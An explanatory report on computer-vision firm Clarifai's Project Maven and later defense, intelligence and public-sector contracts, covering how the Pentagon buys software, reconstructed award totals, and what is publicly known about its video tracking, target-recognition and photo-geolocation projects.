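# Clarifai's defense, intelligence and public-sector contracts after Project Maven

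## Clarifai, Project Maven and how the Pentagon buys AI software

Clarifai is a New York company that makes computer-vision software, which recognizes what a photograph or video shows. Matthew Zeiler, a machine-learning researcher, founded it in 2013, and in its early years it sold mainly to websites and online shops. In 2017 it joined Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for applying computer vision to drone footage. Some employees objected and one resigned publicly, but the company kept selling to the military and the intelligence agencies. In May 2026 Zeiler and the core engineers left for the cloud company Nebius under a deal that excluded this government work.

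Public information about Clarifai's government business is incomplete. Government databases list some of the awards, the most detailed press coverage dates from 2018 and 2019, and much of the rest comes from Clarifai's own announcements. A newly announced agreement with an agency may be worth millions of dollars or involve no payment at all, so it helps to know how the Pentagon buys software when reading these announcements.

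### From ImageNet to the Pentagon

Clarifai made its name in the 2013 round of ImageNet, an annual contest for image-recognition programs. In the classification task, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. ImageNet's official record, *Results of ILSVRC2013*, confirms Clarifai's claim to the top five places. Its five entries had error rates from 11.2 to 12.5 percent, and the next team, from the National University of Singapore, had 13.0 percent. All five entries came from Zeiler, the only member of Clarifai's team, and his network took ten days to train on a single graphics chip.

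Clarifai does not appear in the results for the contest's detection task, in which programs had to locate each object within a picture. Analysts need detection for drone footage because they have to know where the trucks are, not just that the frame contains one.

Clarifai then sold its software to commercial clients, who used it to search web forums for indecent images or sort goods in online stores, according to Bloomberg's 2018 article *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy*, which drew on several former employees. Most contracts were small, a few customers supplied most of the revenue, and sales were slow in 2017. Zeiler told Bloomberg that the company, which had raised $40 million, had no cash-flow problems.

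Three people also told Bloomberg that staff had once discussed whether to accept pornography companies and the military as customers, and that Clarifai had decided to avoid both. Zeiler agreed that there had been early discussions but said he had never ruled out military work. The Pentagon hired Clarifai for Maven in the summer of 2017, on a contract significantly larger than any of Clarifai's commercial deals. One former employee called the contract a lifeline, but Zeiler disputed that.

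### Project Maven

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, created Project Maven in April 2017. The program first focused on full-motion video, the continuous footage that drones, aircraft and other sensors record. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the military had more cameras in the air than trained analysts to watch them, and some footage was never reviewed, as the think tank CSIS recounts in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Maven's software, intended first for the campaign against ISIS, was meant to find and label people, vehicles and other objects so that analysts could focus on the relevant footage.

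Clarifai was one of several suppliers. Google, the best known, chose in 2018 not to renew its contract after an employee petition and several resignations. About ten Clarifai employees worked on the project. In the company statement *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018), Zeiler wrote that they used the same version of the technology that any developer could buy. He probably meant the underlying platform and not the models built on it, since an off-the-shelf product would hardly need a dedicated team working through holidays. The statement does not cover what the models detected or how accurate they were.

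Maven began in the office of the under secretary of defense for intelligence. In 2022 the Biden administration divided it between the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). NGA specializes in geospatial intelligence, which is information about places and activities drawn from imagery and location data. It took over Maven's geospatial work in January 2023, according to the official page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, and now produces the computer-vision models and their detections. Clarifai's kind of work, recognizing objects in imagery, falls within NGA's part of Maven.

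The better-known Maven Smart System is a separate system built by the data-analysis company Palantir. It combines NGA's detections with many other feeds on one map, where an officer can choose a target, compare the available weapons and order a strike. CSIS reports that US forces used it to help hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran.

On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Smart System a program of record, which gives it its own line in the defense budget, and to move its administration from NGA to the CDAO. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) does not establish what will happen to NGA's own Maven. Katrina Manson, who has written a book on the program, told the outlet that nothing would change there on paper, but said this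 needed checking.

The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office after an executive order in September 2026 required agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In November, its spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Smart System program (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

### The dispute inside the company

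Clarifai's Maven team first worked in a windowless room with its glass doors covered. Accounts differ on how much the team knew. Zeiler told NPR, for *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons*, that everyone on the project was briefed before writing any code. Another person on the project told NPR that many in the room were not entirely clear what the technology was for, and three former employees gave Bloomberg a similar account. Both accounts may be partly true, since Clarifai's own statement describes the first disclosure to the wider staff only as news of "a government initiative". Former employees said the Pentagon connection emerged over the following months.

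The work became public in June 2018, after Amy Liu, an employee on the project, complained to the Department of Defense that Clarifai had suffered a security breach and then spoke to Wired. Wired reported on June 12 that a person or group in Russia had hacked the company and that Clarifai had not promptly told the Pentagon, according to Axios' *AI company working on DOD project reportedly breached* (2018). Liu said the contract was worth $7 million for six months. Clarifai would not comment on the figure.

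Zeiler replied the next day with the statement already quoted, which confirmed the Maven work and denied that any breach had put customer data at risk. He said that an untargeted bot had reached one isolated research server, and that an outside security firm had found that the bot had accessed no data or code. He also said that Clarifai had notified its customers, including the relevant Pentagon team, once the assessment was complete, which does not contradict Wired's point about delay. Liu later told Bloomberg that a settlement barred her from giving an interview.

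Clarifai then expanded its government work. In May 2018 it had hired Sean Alger, who had experience selling software to government, and later that year it formed a Washington subsidiary, Neural Net One, to handle government contracts. The new office had 11 people, more than a tenth of the company's staff. Alger cited an internal poll as evidence that employees had grown comfortable with Maven but gave no figures. Former employees who had objected told Bloomberg they could not judge how many colleagues agreed with them.

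On January 16, 2019, Liz O'Sullivan, Clarifai's director of customer solutions according to UNC Alumni's *Sounding an Alarm About AI*, sent Zeiler a letter and copied the whole staff. She asked whether the company would tell employees who its customers were, whether it would vet how they used the software, and whether it cared if the software hurt people. In the ACLU's *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work* (2019), O'Sullivan writes that she also asked Zeiler to sign a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each strike.

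Zeiler answered at a staff meeting about a week later. O'Sullivan recalls him saying that the technology would probably go into weapons, including autonomous ones, and she quit the next day. The New York Times reported the meeting on March 1. Zeiler made a similar prediction to NPR. He said Clarifai would not build missiles itself, but said of its technology, "I do think it will make its way into autonomous weapons."

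### How a small company sells to the government

Many small firms start with Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), which requires the large federal research agencies to reserve part of their outside research budgets for small companies. Phase I pays for a short feasibility study and Phase II for a prototype. Phase III covers any later purchase that grows out of the earlier work. The agency pays for that purchase with non-SBIR funds and can make it without a new competition, so a small Phase I study may be worth far more to a company than the initial award.

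Since 1982, SBIR and a sister program have put more than $81 billion into over 34,000 firms, according to the University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law* (2026). The program's legal authority lapsed after September 30, 2025. It was renewed on April 13, 2026, through September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). During the lapse, the Pentagon told companies that existing contracts remained valid, but it paused new solicitations and let pending awards proceed only if fiscal year 2025 money remained, the American Institute of Physics reported.

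A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a research partnership rather than a purchase. A federal laboratory contributes staff, facilities or data, the company contributes its own people and technology, and the agreement sets out who owns the results. The laboratory cannot pay the company, but the company gains access to government users and their problems, and sometimes to data it could not get elsewhere.

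When an agency buys, it signs a prime award with one company, which may pass part of the work to others as subawards. A small supplier working under a subaward reports to the prime contractor and is paid by it. Maven has used this arrangement from the start. ECS, which describes itself as a lead Maven prime contractor since 2017, is responsible for bringing other firms into the program and says more than 1,500 models have been delivered to the government since then. ECS does not name Clarifai, and it is unclear from the 2018 reporting whether Clarifai's Maven contract came directly from the Pentagon or through another company.

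The headline value of a prime award is often a ceiling on future orders. The amount an agency has committed, called its "obligations", is usually smaller. Palantir's 2024 contract for the Maven Smart System had a ceiling of $480 million, which the Pentagon raised to nearly $1.3 billion a year later in anticipation of demand.

Contract vehicles are meant to save time. The government negotiates terms once, and agencies then order from the resulting catalog. Many software makers are not on these vehicles and rely on a reseller that is. The agency pays the reseller, which then pays the maker.

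The Pentagon also runs an online marketplace, Tradewinds, where companies submit short pitch videos for assessment. If a video passes, the product becomes "awardable." The assessment then counts as the competition, so any Pentagon office may go straight to negotiating a contract, though none is required to.

| Route | Does the company get money? | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| SBIR Phases I and II | Yes, from the reserved research budget | Company, agency, amount and usually a summary, in the program's award database |
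| SBIR Phase III | Yes, from other funds | A contract record, not always with the SBIR label |
| CRADA | No; the company may even pay the laboratory | Often just a press release, as no complete public register exists |
| Prime award | Yes | Recipient, dates and obligations in the federal spending database; Pentagon entries appear after 90 days |
| Subaward | Yes, from the company above it | An entry only if the prime contractor reports one; subcontractors further down the chain do not appear |
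| Contract vehicle | Only when an agency places an order | The listing, often with prices; orders appear as contract records |
| Sale through a reseller | Yes, less the reseller's share | A record in the reseller's name, which may not mention the software's maker |
| "Awardable" listing | No | The company's announcement; only government buyers can watch the videos |

Classified contracts do not appear in the public spending database, which is a serious gap for a company that sells to intelligence agencies. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that no sale took place. A press release is not proof of a sale either, unless it names a contract and a sum.

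Analysts often can't use a vendor's software as soon as a contract is signed, because much military and intelligence work happens on networks that the government keeps separate from the public internet. SIPR, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, carries information classified up to secret, and JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries information up to top secret. Software has to run on these networks without connecting to its maker's servers, and a government official has to authorize it first. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, describing such integration as far more work than putting software on a public cloud. Clarifai was already working under a similar constraint in 2018, when Zeiler wrote that its government customers did not use the company's own infrastructure.

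## Contracts and money since 2019

Most of Clarifai's known government money since 2019 came through ECS, a lead contractor for Project Maven. ECS gave Clarifai subawards worth $25.2 million between August 2019 and March 2021. Clarifai's direct awards total roughly $5 million, a figure that is partly an estimate.

| Date | Agency and work | Route | Sum | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 to March 2021 | Project Maven, through ECS | Subawards | $25.2 million | Outside research, from federal subaward data |
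| March 2020 (announced) | Air Force: finding defects in aircraft | SBIR Phase I | Undisclosed; probably $50,000 to $250,000 | Company statement |
| April 2021 to February 2022 | NGA: locating photographs (HM047621C0036) | SBIR Phase I | Unconfirmed; probably about $100,000 | Official record, in a commercial database |
| June 2021 | Army: trial of an image-labeling tool | CRADA | No payment from the Army | Company statement, in the trade press |
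| April 2022 to July 2023 | NGA: locating photographs (HM047622C0018) | SBIR Phase II | Unconfirmed; probably about $1 million | Official record, in a commercial database |
| April 2025 (announced) | Air Force Research Laboratory: video analysis | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Company statement |
| March 2026 to December 2027 | Air Force: imagery analysis (FA864926P0013) | SBIR Phase II | $1,249,676 | Official record, in a commercial database |
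| Unknown, before June 2026 | Washington Headquarters Services, a Pentagon support agency: purpose unknown | Prime award | $140,928 | Official record, in a commercial directory |

### The Maven subawards

The Maven figure comes from Tech Inquiry, a research group that tracks government contracts. In *Easy as PAI (Publicly Available Information)*, Jack Poulson (2021) identified three ECS contracts, code-named Kubera, Pavement and Avalanche, and added up the subawards reported under them. He tied the contracts to Maven through references in the subaward descriptions. A January 2022 report by the Pentagon's inspector general partly confirmed this link by listing Kubera and Pavement among Maven's contracts, as Poulson (2022) points out in *Data Fusion, "Publicly Available Information", and Project Maven*. Avalanche began after the period the report covered.

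Clarifai ranked second among the subcontractors with $25.2 million, behind Microsoft ($31.6 million) and ahead of Palantir ($24.2 million) and Amazon Web Services ($19.2 million). This was a large sum for Clarifai, which had raised $40 million from investors by late 2018.

Besides building models for full-motion drone video and deploying them on classified networks, Clarifai developed algorithms for multispectral satellite images, which record several bands of light, some of them invisible to the eye. It also worked on a filter for "NSFW" (sexually explicit or otherwise offensive) pictures in captured enemy material and publicly available information, much like the filters it had sold to web forums.

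One subaward, which Poulson places under Kubera, is described as "Development of Facial Recognition". Clarifai's press releases in 2020 had already listed facial recognition and face clustering, which groups pictures of the same person, among the products it provided to the Department of Defense. The subaward description records what a contractor ordered and is not evidence that the software worked. It remains unknown whose faces the software was meant to recognize, how accurate it was, and whether anyone used it in an operation.

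The $25.2 million figure may be too low. The Pentagon has confirmed that Google worked on Maven under ECS, yet Poulson found no subaward in Google's name, so the data can omit suppliers. The count also starts in August 2019, two years after Clarifai joined the program.

It is still unclear how the Pentagon paid Clarifai in those first two years, but the money probably came through another company then too. Companies generally have to register with the government before they can hold a federal contract directly, and Clarifai's current registration dates from February 14, 2019, according to *CLARIFAI, INC*, an entry in Sweetspot's directory of federal contractors. The entry also lists no direct award near $7 million, which was the value of the first contract according to Amy Liu, the employee who made the Maven work public.

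In October 2024, Clarifai (2024) announced a partnership with another contractor, Crimson Phoenix, a Virginia data company that had recently won an Army research contract on autonomous care for combat casualties. Crimson Phoenix planned to use Clarifai's platform to label medical images. Neither company disclosed a price.

### The deleted records

Part of the evidence for the Maven total is no longer in the government's database. In *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* (2024), Poulson reported that the public records of two ECS contracts had disappeared. One was Pavement, a $142 million contract on which Clarifai had worked. The other, worth $52.25 million, paid for collecting open-source and commercially available data on an Army network. Poulson does not name Clarifai among its subcontractors.

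Ten days after Poulson asked about the deletions, a Pentagon official cited two provisions of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing:

- **FAR 4.606(c)** lists eleven types of contract action that agencies can keep out of the procurement database. Two of them cover information that is classified or would compromise national security.
- **FAR 4.606(d)** covers agencies that are not subject to the regulation at all, such as the CIA.

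The Pentagon would not tell Poulson which exempt agency it meant, or whether the national-security provisions applied. Both provisions concern what agencies may leave out of the database. They do not explain why the Pentagon published these records and then removed them years later.

Tech Inquiry kept copies of the deleted records, so other researchers can still check Poulson's figure. For Pavement, however, they have to rely on his copy instead of the government's.

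### The small research awards

Clarifai's first announced Air Force award came from AFWERX, the service's innovation office. In March 2020, Clarifai (2020) said it had received a Phase I SBIR "grant" to explore whether computer vision could find defects and anomalies in aircraft. It called the work predictive maintenance, which usually means forecasting when a part will fail, but the work it described was closer to automated inspection.

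Clarifai did not disclose the award's value. Air Force Phase I awards usually run from $50,000 to $250,000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Latest Small Business Tech Contracts Include Airborne AI, VR Training*. Clarifai's award may be at the bottom of that range. In 2019 the software company Falkonry received $50,000 for a three-month Phase I study under an Air Force open call, according to inknowvation's *Open Call for Innovative Defense-Related Dual-Purpose Technologies/Solutions*. Companies pursue such small studies because they can lead to much larger awards. Falkonry's awards under that project eventually reached $7.9 million.

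NGA then funded a two-phase Clarifai project on working out where a photograph was taken. inknowvation's *Region Reduction* dates Phase I from April 22, 2021, to February 2, 2022, and Phase II from April 15, 2022, to July 18, 2023. If Clarifai was paid about as much as other companies were for similar contracts, the two phases were worth about $1.1 million together. According to inknowvation's *CHATMAN Phase II*, NGA paid another small company, the Stratagem Group, $99,941 for a 2022 Phase I study and about $970,000 for the second phase. The official SBIR entry for a 2025 Phase II contract with the software company Kitware, *Artificial Intelligence Multimodal Damage Assessment (AI-MDA)*, gives $999,998.

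Under the June 2021 CRADA, the Army's night-vision directorate agreed to evaluate Clarifai's labeling tool. Zeiler said the agreement would give the company "an accelerated path" to helping the Army label data, according to Defense Advancement's *Clarifai Signs Agreement for Large-scale Data Labeling*. Sweetspot lists no direct Army award to Clarifai as of May 2026, so any later Army purchase of the tool was made through another company or outside the public record.

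The next known award came three years after the start of NGA's Phase II contract. On April 29, 2025, Clarifai (2025) announced a contract from the Air Force Research Laboratory to develop software that labels objects in full-motion video. The company named the Texas Defense Innovation Forum as a partner but did not give the contract's value, number or end date.

The Air Force award of March 5, 2026, is much better documented. HigherGov's *FA864926P0013* (2026) lists a fixed price of $1,249,676, all of it already committed, and an end date of December 6, 2027. HigherGov estimates that this pays for about three full-time staff. The Air Force made the award during the lapse in SBIR's legal authority, so it had probably chosen Clarifai's proposal earlier and paid for it with leftover fiscal year 2025 money.

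### What "655 bids" means

HigherGov lists 655 bids for the 2026 award, but Clarifai almost certainly did not compete against 654 other companies for an imagery analysis contract.

The award's topic code, AFX255-DPCSO3, follows the same pattern as the code in the Department of the Air Force's *Commercial Solutions Opening Direct-to-Phase-II (D2P2) x23.6* (2023). In this kind of open call, companies propose their own uses for commercial technology, and the Air Force can fund many of the proposals. "Direct to Phase II" means a company skips the feasibility study because it can already show that its idea is workable. The 655 bids are most likely all the proposals submitted under the topic, whatever they were about.

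Another award supports this reading. On February 27, 2026, a week before Clarifai's award, the Air Force Research Laboratory gave Protopia AI a $1.2 million order for work on aircraft quality checks, according to Federal Compass' *AFWERX (RG) Awarded Contracts*. The two orders look like part of one batch because their numbers, FA864926P0002 for Protopia and FA864926P0013 for Clarifai, are in the same series, although Federal Compass does not list Protopia's topic code. It is impossible to tell how selective the call was without knowing how many proposals the Air Force funded.

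### Are the 2025 and 2026 Air Force awards connected?

The 2025 contract and the 2026 project are probably not formally connected. Both came from the Air Force Research Laboratory, but this is weak evidence of a connection because the laboratory's SBIR contracting office handles awards on many unrelated subjects. Their subjects overlap only loosely. The 2025 contract was for video, while the 2026 project is titled "enhancing imagery exploitation intelligence through AI augmentation".

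The program's rules also make a connection between the 2025 contract and the 2026 project less likely. The Department of the Air Force's *24.1 Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) Direct to Phase II (D2P2)* instructions barred companies from basing their evidence of feasibility on earlier SBIR work or anything that logically extended from it. If the same rule applied to the later call, and if the 2025 contract was an SBIR award, Clarifai could not have presented the 2026 project as its continuation. Clarifai has not disclosed whether the 2025 contract was an SBIR award. The same engineers may well have worked on both, but there is no documented link between the two.

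### Adding up the totals

In May 2026, Sweetspot listed six prime awards to Clarifai, worth a total of $2,387,229. Five came from the Air Force, for $2,246,301, and one from Washington Headquarters Services, for $140,928. It also listed two subawards worth $10,618,334, more than four times the prime total.

Both totals are too low. The Air Force and Washington Headquarters Services amounts add up to exactly $2,387,229, so the two NGA contracts are not included. As an intelligence agency, NGA may have kept them out of the procurement data that such directories use, even though they appear in SBIR records.

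The March 2026 award is also missing from Sweetspot, which showed no active awards even though this one runs until December 2027. This is probably because the Pentagon delays releasing contract data by 90 days, so the award was not due to appear until early June. Adding it brings the direct total to $3,636,905, and the two NGA contracts would raise that to about $4.7 million.

Sweetspot listed no active awards, so the 2025 video contract had either ended by May 2026 or was not in the data. It could be an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible contract that falls outside the usual purchasing rules. Poulson notes that the federal spending database leaves out such agreements.

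Clarifai seems to have announced at most two of the five Air Force awards that Sweetspot lists, in 2020 and 2025. Five Phase I awards of the usual size would total no more than $1.25 million, so at least one of the five was probably larger.

The gap in the subaward figures is much wider, at $14.6 million. One possible reason is that Sweetspot's entry covers only Clarifai, Inc., whereas Poulson also counted money paid to its government subsidiary, Neural Net One. Another possible reason is that deleting the Pavement record also removed the subawards under that contract. Both reasons may apply. Poulson's figure is the better guide to what Clarifai earned from Maven, since he counted before the deletion and included the subsidiary.

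By his figure, the subawards were worth about five times as much as the known direct awards, and they were concentrated in a short period. No comparable total exists for the years after March 2021. The largest confirmed direct award since then, made in March 2026, is worth about a twentieth as much as the Maven subawards. Clarifai may have replaced the Maven money with classified work or sales through other companies, but the public record contains no sign of a contract on that scale.

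### Tradewinds and the reseller listings

On June 20, 2024, Clarifai (2024) announced that it had become "awardable" on Tradewinds, the Pentagon's online marketplace. The assessors had scored only a pitch video, and the status does not show that any Pentagon office bought the software. Clarifai presented the status as recognition of its software's "excellence, reliability, and potential to drive innovation".

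When an office buys through Tradewinds, the purchase gets its own contract record. In September 2025, for instance, the Navy placed a $200,000 order with Pytho AI for wargaming services at the National Defense University. The order's description, reproduced in Federal Compass' *51 Information Awarded Contracts*, names the marketplace. None of the descriptions of Clarifai's identified contracts mentions Tradewinds. The purpose of the Washington Headquarters Services award is unknown, so it might be a Tradewinds purchase, but no specific evidence suggests that.

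Clarifai's software is also available through DLT, which resells technology to government agencies. DLT lists it under four contract vehicles, one of which, the General Services Administration's schedule, is open to states as well as federal agencies. The listing doesn't include sales figures, and searching the spending data for Clarifai's name could miss any orders, since they would normally be recorded under DLT's.

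### The customers Clarifai names

Clarifai describes itself as "trusted by JSOC, NGA, and DHS" on its government page, *AI for Military, Civilian, Intelligence, and State Agencies*. JSOC is the Joint Special Operations Command, which carries out some of the military's most secret missions, and DHS is the Department of Homeland Security. In the Crimson Phoenix announcement, Clarifai instead named US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), NGA, DHS and the Department of Defense, and said it had delivered AI for programs within them "for years".

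The public record confirms two of these customers. NGA awarded Clarifai the two SBIR contracts, and the Department of Defense has paid it directly and through ECS.

No public contract connects Clarifai with JSOC or SOCOM, which may be a single customer because JSOC is part of SOCOM. The claim that Clarifai worked for them is plausible, since special operations contracts are often secret and Clarifai says it has a top secret facility clearance. A company can get such a clearance only if an agency or another cleared contractor sponsors it for classified work. But any agency or cleared contractor involved in Maven could have been the sponsor, so the clearance does not confirm a contract with JSOC.

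There is even less evidence for the DHS claim. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that border security was one of the markets Clarifai had in mind when it set up Neural Net One, but no DHS award to either company is known. Maven was linked to DHS through a search-and-rescue project involving a Coast Guard aircraft, but that project came under the Avalanche contract, and Clarifai is not among the Avalanche subcontractors Poulson names. Much of DHS's purchasing is unclassified, so secrecy is a weaker explanation for the lack of a known award than it is for JSOC. If DHS bought the software at all, it more likely did so through a reseller or a larger contractor.

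## Video analysis, target recognition and geolocation

Clarifai's known defense and intelligence projects include labeling images, following objects in video, pointing out possible targets to soldiers and working out where photographs were taken. Neither Clarifai nor its government customers appear to have published accuracy figures for any of these projects, so the public record covers what the software was meant to do much better than how well it worked.

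### Labeling the data

A detection model learns from examples that people have labeled, usually by drawing a box around each object and naming it. Clarifai makes a tool for this labeling, Scribe Labeler, which the Army's night-vision directorate agreed to evaluate in 2021. Clarifai (2021) said the agreement concerned large collections of electro-optical and infrared data. Electro-optical cameras mostly record visible light, while thermal infrared cameras record heat, so they work in the dark.

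Video is slow to label because it contains so many images. An hour at 30 frames a second has 108,000 frames, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need 300 hours. Labeling tools typically reduce this work by having a model draw boxes around objects for people to correct. A hurried reviewer may accept the model's mistakes, which then become part of the training data for the next model.

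The examples also have to resemble the footage the camera will record in use. Esri, which makes mapping software, says in *Track objects in motion imagery* that tracking a truck on a highway takes labeled examples of trucks from many angles, all drawn from moving footage. Infrared makes this harder because a truck that has just been driven looks different from one that has been parked overnight, and neither looks much like a truck in a daytime photograph.

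Different military offices also label similar data separately. Ellen Lord, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, said in Clarifai's announcement that the agreement might cut the cost of this duplication. In related work described in abstracts published by SPIE, the optics society, researchers at the Army center that includes the night-vision directorate created a common file format that keeps images, sensor data and labels together so that target-recognition teams could share them. They also trained models on a large set of computer-generated images and tested them on real infrared ones, which could reduce the need for hand labeling.

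The Army and Clarifai have not published the results of the Scribe Labeler evaluation, so it is unknown whether the tool saved time or how its labels compared with those made by hand.

### Finding and following objects in video

The Air Force Research Laboratory's 2025 video contract concerns the next stage, in which a trained model analyzes new footage. Clarifai said the aim was to reduce the mental load on analysts but did not describe its method. The company's public documentation does explain how its commercial video tools work, and the Air Force version probably follows the same general steps:

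1. The software splits the video into still frames.
2. A detection model draws a box around each object it finds and attaches a confidence score.
3. The model classifies the object, for instance as a truck or a person. Many models do this at the same time as detection.
4. A tracker works out which boxes in successive frames show the same object and gives them a shared number.
5. The system alerts an analyst when an object meets some condition, such as a vehicle entering a marked area.

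Tracking is necessary because a detection model processes each frame separately. Clarifai's *Object Tracking* explains that such a model can find a person in two consecutive frames but cannot identify them as the same person. Without tracking, a truck in view for ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second would produce 300 separate detections.

*Tracker* describes four trackers that Clarifai offers. The simplest measures the distance between the centers of boxes in successive frames and treats boxes that are close together as the same object. It can confuse two vehicles that pass each other. A second tracker uses each object's position and speed to predict where it will be next, then finds the best overall match between predictions and new detections. A third also compares appearance, which helps it recognize an object that has been out of sight.

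The fourth, BYTE Tracker, uses detections that simpler trackers throw away. It first matches high-confidence boxes to existing tracks, then tries to match the leftover tracks to low-confidence boxes. This helps when a truck drives under trees, because the detector may still pick up part of the truck but give it a low score.

Drone footage is harder to analyze than most video because the camera moves too, so even a parked truck drifts across the frame. Clarifai's competitor Scale AI (2023) called object tracking in aerial imagery "largely an unsolved problem". It argued that academic trackers relied on nearly perfect detections from fixed cameras on the ground.

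#### A worked example of false alarms

A hypothetical detector that reports a nonexistent vehicle in 0.1 percent of frames would raise 108 false alarms in an hour of video (108,000 frames), or nearly two a minute. The error rate is invented and does not describe Clarifai's software.

A tracker can filter out many false detections by ignoring any object that appears in fewer than, say, five consecutive frames. If the errors were scattered at random, they would almost never last five frames, and the analyst would see almost no false alarms.

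In practice, errors cluster, because a rock that looks like a truck in one frame will probably look like one in the next. If the 108 errors came from four rocks, each in view for 27 frames, all four would pass the filter and the analyst would get four false alarms. Raising the minimum to 30 frames would remove them, but it would also remove every real vehicle visible for less than a second. Roboflow, which makes computer-vision tools, warns users of this trade-off in its version of the tracker. Clarifai's trackers have a similar setting, but the company has not disclosed what values its government customers use.

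Tracking also cannot recover a vehicle the detector never finds. Small, slow objects are especially easy to miss because they cover few pixels and barely change between frames. In *Image Preprocessing and YOLO Architectures for Enhanced Small and Slow-Moving Object Detection*, Velychko, Singh and colleagues add older signal-processing techniques to modern detectors to help find such objects in satellite video.

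#### How far the Air Force projects go

The 2025 announcement mentions detection and classification but not tracking or alerts. Clarifai had already offered tracking to government buyers, and it listed people tracking in full-motion video among its demonstrations at GEOINT, an intelligence trade conference (Clarifai, 2024).

Alerts are harder to generate because the software has to determine what matters as well as what is there. Bosch, Nassar and colleagues (2020), at the contractor Accenture Federal Services, designed a system for aerial video that catalogs objects and flags events that depart from the usual pattern. There is no public evidence that the Air Force asked Clarifai for anything similar.

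Even less is known about the Air Force's March 2026 award for imagery exploitation. This is the military's term for extracting intelligence from pictures, so the project could involve any of the steps above. HigherGov lists the contract as performance-based, which normally means the buyer specifies the results it wants and lets the company choose the method. The public entry does not identify the required results, the sensors or the objects of interest.

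### Target recognition at Project Convergence

In 2021 Clarifai demonstrated aided target recognition at Project Convergence, a series of Army experiments in connecting sensors, commanders and weapons. Aided target recognition software detects and classifies possible military targets and shows them to a human operator.

This project is closer to the use of weapons than Clarifai's other documented projects. The experiments used ground and air sensors to recognize targets, according to *Project Convergence 21*, a video from DVIDS, the military's media service. They aimed in part to coordinate fire support and shorten the time between spotting a target and shooting at it. Aided target recognition leaves the decision to a person, but a shorter timeline gives that person less time to check the software's suggestion.

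Clarifai (2021) said it had collected and analyzed data at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The data covered several types of target, moving in different ways and at different distances, and the company varied the sensor's angle and field of view. These variations make sense because a distant vehicle may cover only a few pixels, a wider field of view shrinks it further, and a tank looks very different from above than from the side.

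Clarifai reported that it "was able to detect and track the motion" of the targets. It did not say how many targets it missed, how many false alarms it produced or how performance changed with distance. It did not mention night, bad weather, camouflage or decoys.

The demonstration involved what Zeiler called "embedded edge products", meaning software that runs on or near the sensor instead of in a distant data center. He said they included models for classification, detection and segmentation, which traces an object's outline instead of drawing a box around it. He also said they were "designed for high accuracy", which is a design goal, not a test result. Clarifai did not name the hardware or specify which models ran on it. *Deploy AI to edge devices* describes the company's current edge product, which uses models that need little memory and synchronizes with the main platform later, but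 the 2021 version may have been different.

Clarifai published its announcement on August 3, three months before the Army article *Yuma Proving Ground supports cutting-edge technology testing during PC 21* (Schauer, 2021) reported that Project Convergence had returned to the site. The timing suggests that Clarifai's work was part of the preparations, but it is unclear whether soldiers used its software in the later experiments.

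### Locating photographs for NGA

Clarifai's two NGA projects concerned ground-level photographs that lacked location data. To work out where such a photograph was taken, analysts compare its ridgelines, vegetation and buildings with terrain models and overhead images. This is very slow and often fails, according to the research institute SRI, and it is not feasible when analysts have little idea where to start looking.

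#### Estimating the camera's tilt

The first project, which began in 2021, was about pitch and roll. Pitch is how far the camera points up or down, and roll is how far it leans to one side. Analysts need both to compare a photograph with a terrain model. At 10 kilometers, a one-degree error in pitch shifts a ridge up or down by about 175 meters, which could be enough for an analyst to match it to the wrong mountain.

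Analysts were recovering these angles largely by hand. According to another company's proposal in inknowvation, NGA wanted software that would find the horizon, estimate pitch and roll from it and calculate the likely error, all without the camera's own data. Hills and buildings often hide the true horizon, which makes this difficult. Physical Optics Corporation, which had a separate NGA contract for the same task, proposed to locate the true horizon below the visible skyline.

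Clarifai proposed a neural network that would reuse its existing image-recognition models. These would extract visual features from the photograph, and another model would use them to estimate pitch and roll, each with a margin of uncertainty. The inknowvation abstract lists several ways to add information about the horizon and mentions transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, as a possibility. Clarifai seems not to have settled on a design when it wrote the proposal, and no results are public.

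#### Narrowing the search area

The second project, from 2022 to 2023, was for GLIMPSE, an NGA program that uses terrain and other context to locate images. Clarifai proposed software for region reduction, which means narrowing the area an analyst has to search to find where a photograph was taken.

Clarifai argued that training one model to name the region directly would require "extreme amounts of data and labelling for every region of interest". The most useful clues also differ from picture to picture. In a city, a street sign or an unusual building may reveal the location, while in open country an analyst has to rely on the vegetation and the shape of the land.

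Clarifai therefore proposed to combine several methods:

- **Scene classification** would sort pictures into general types, such as forest or desert. This suits an ordinary classifier because the number of types is limited and each has many examples. Clarifai planned to train some of these models on features from Places365, an MIT project on recognizing kinds of places.
- **Similarity search** would handle landmarks. There are far too many unique landmarks to give each its own category, so the software would look for reference pictures that resemble the one in question.
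- **Analyst logic** would combine the results using reference data and rules based on expert knowledge. For instance, a rule might keep only the dry, mountainous areas that contain a certain style of building.

This design also meant that NGA could add a model for a new mission without retraining the whole system. Clarifai gave hurricane damage and weapons as examples of what new models might look for. The main weakness is that errors can build up, because a wrong answer from one model may exclude the correct region before an analyst sees it. Clarifai's answer was to attach a confidence level to the results and keep a person involved.

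### What Clarifai's researchers found in 2025

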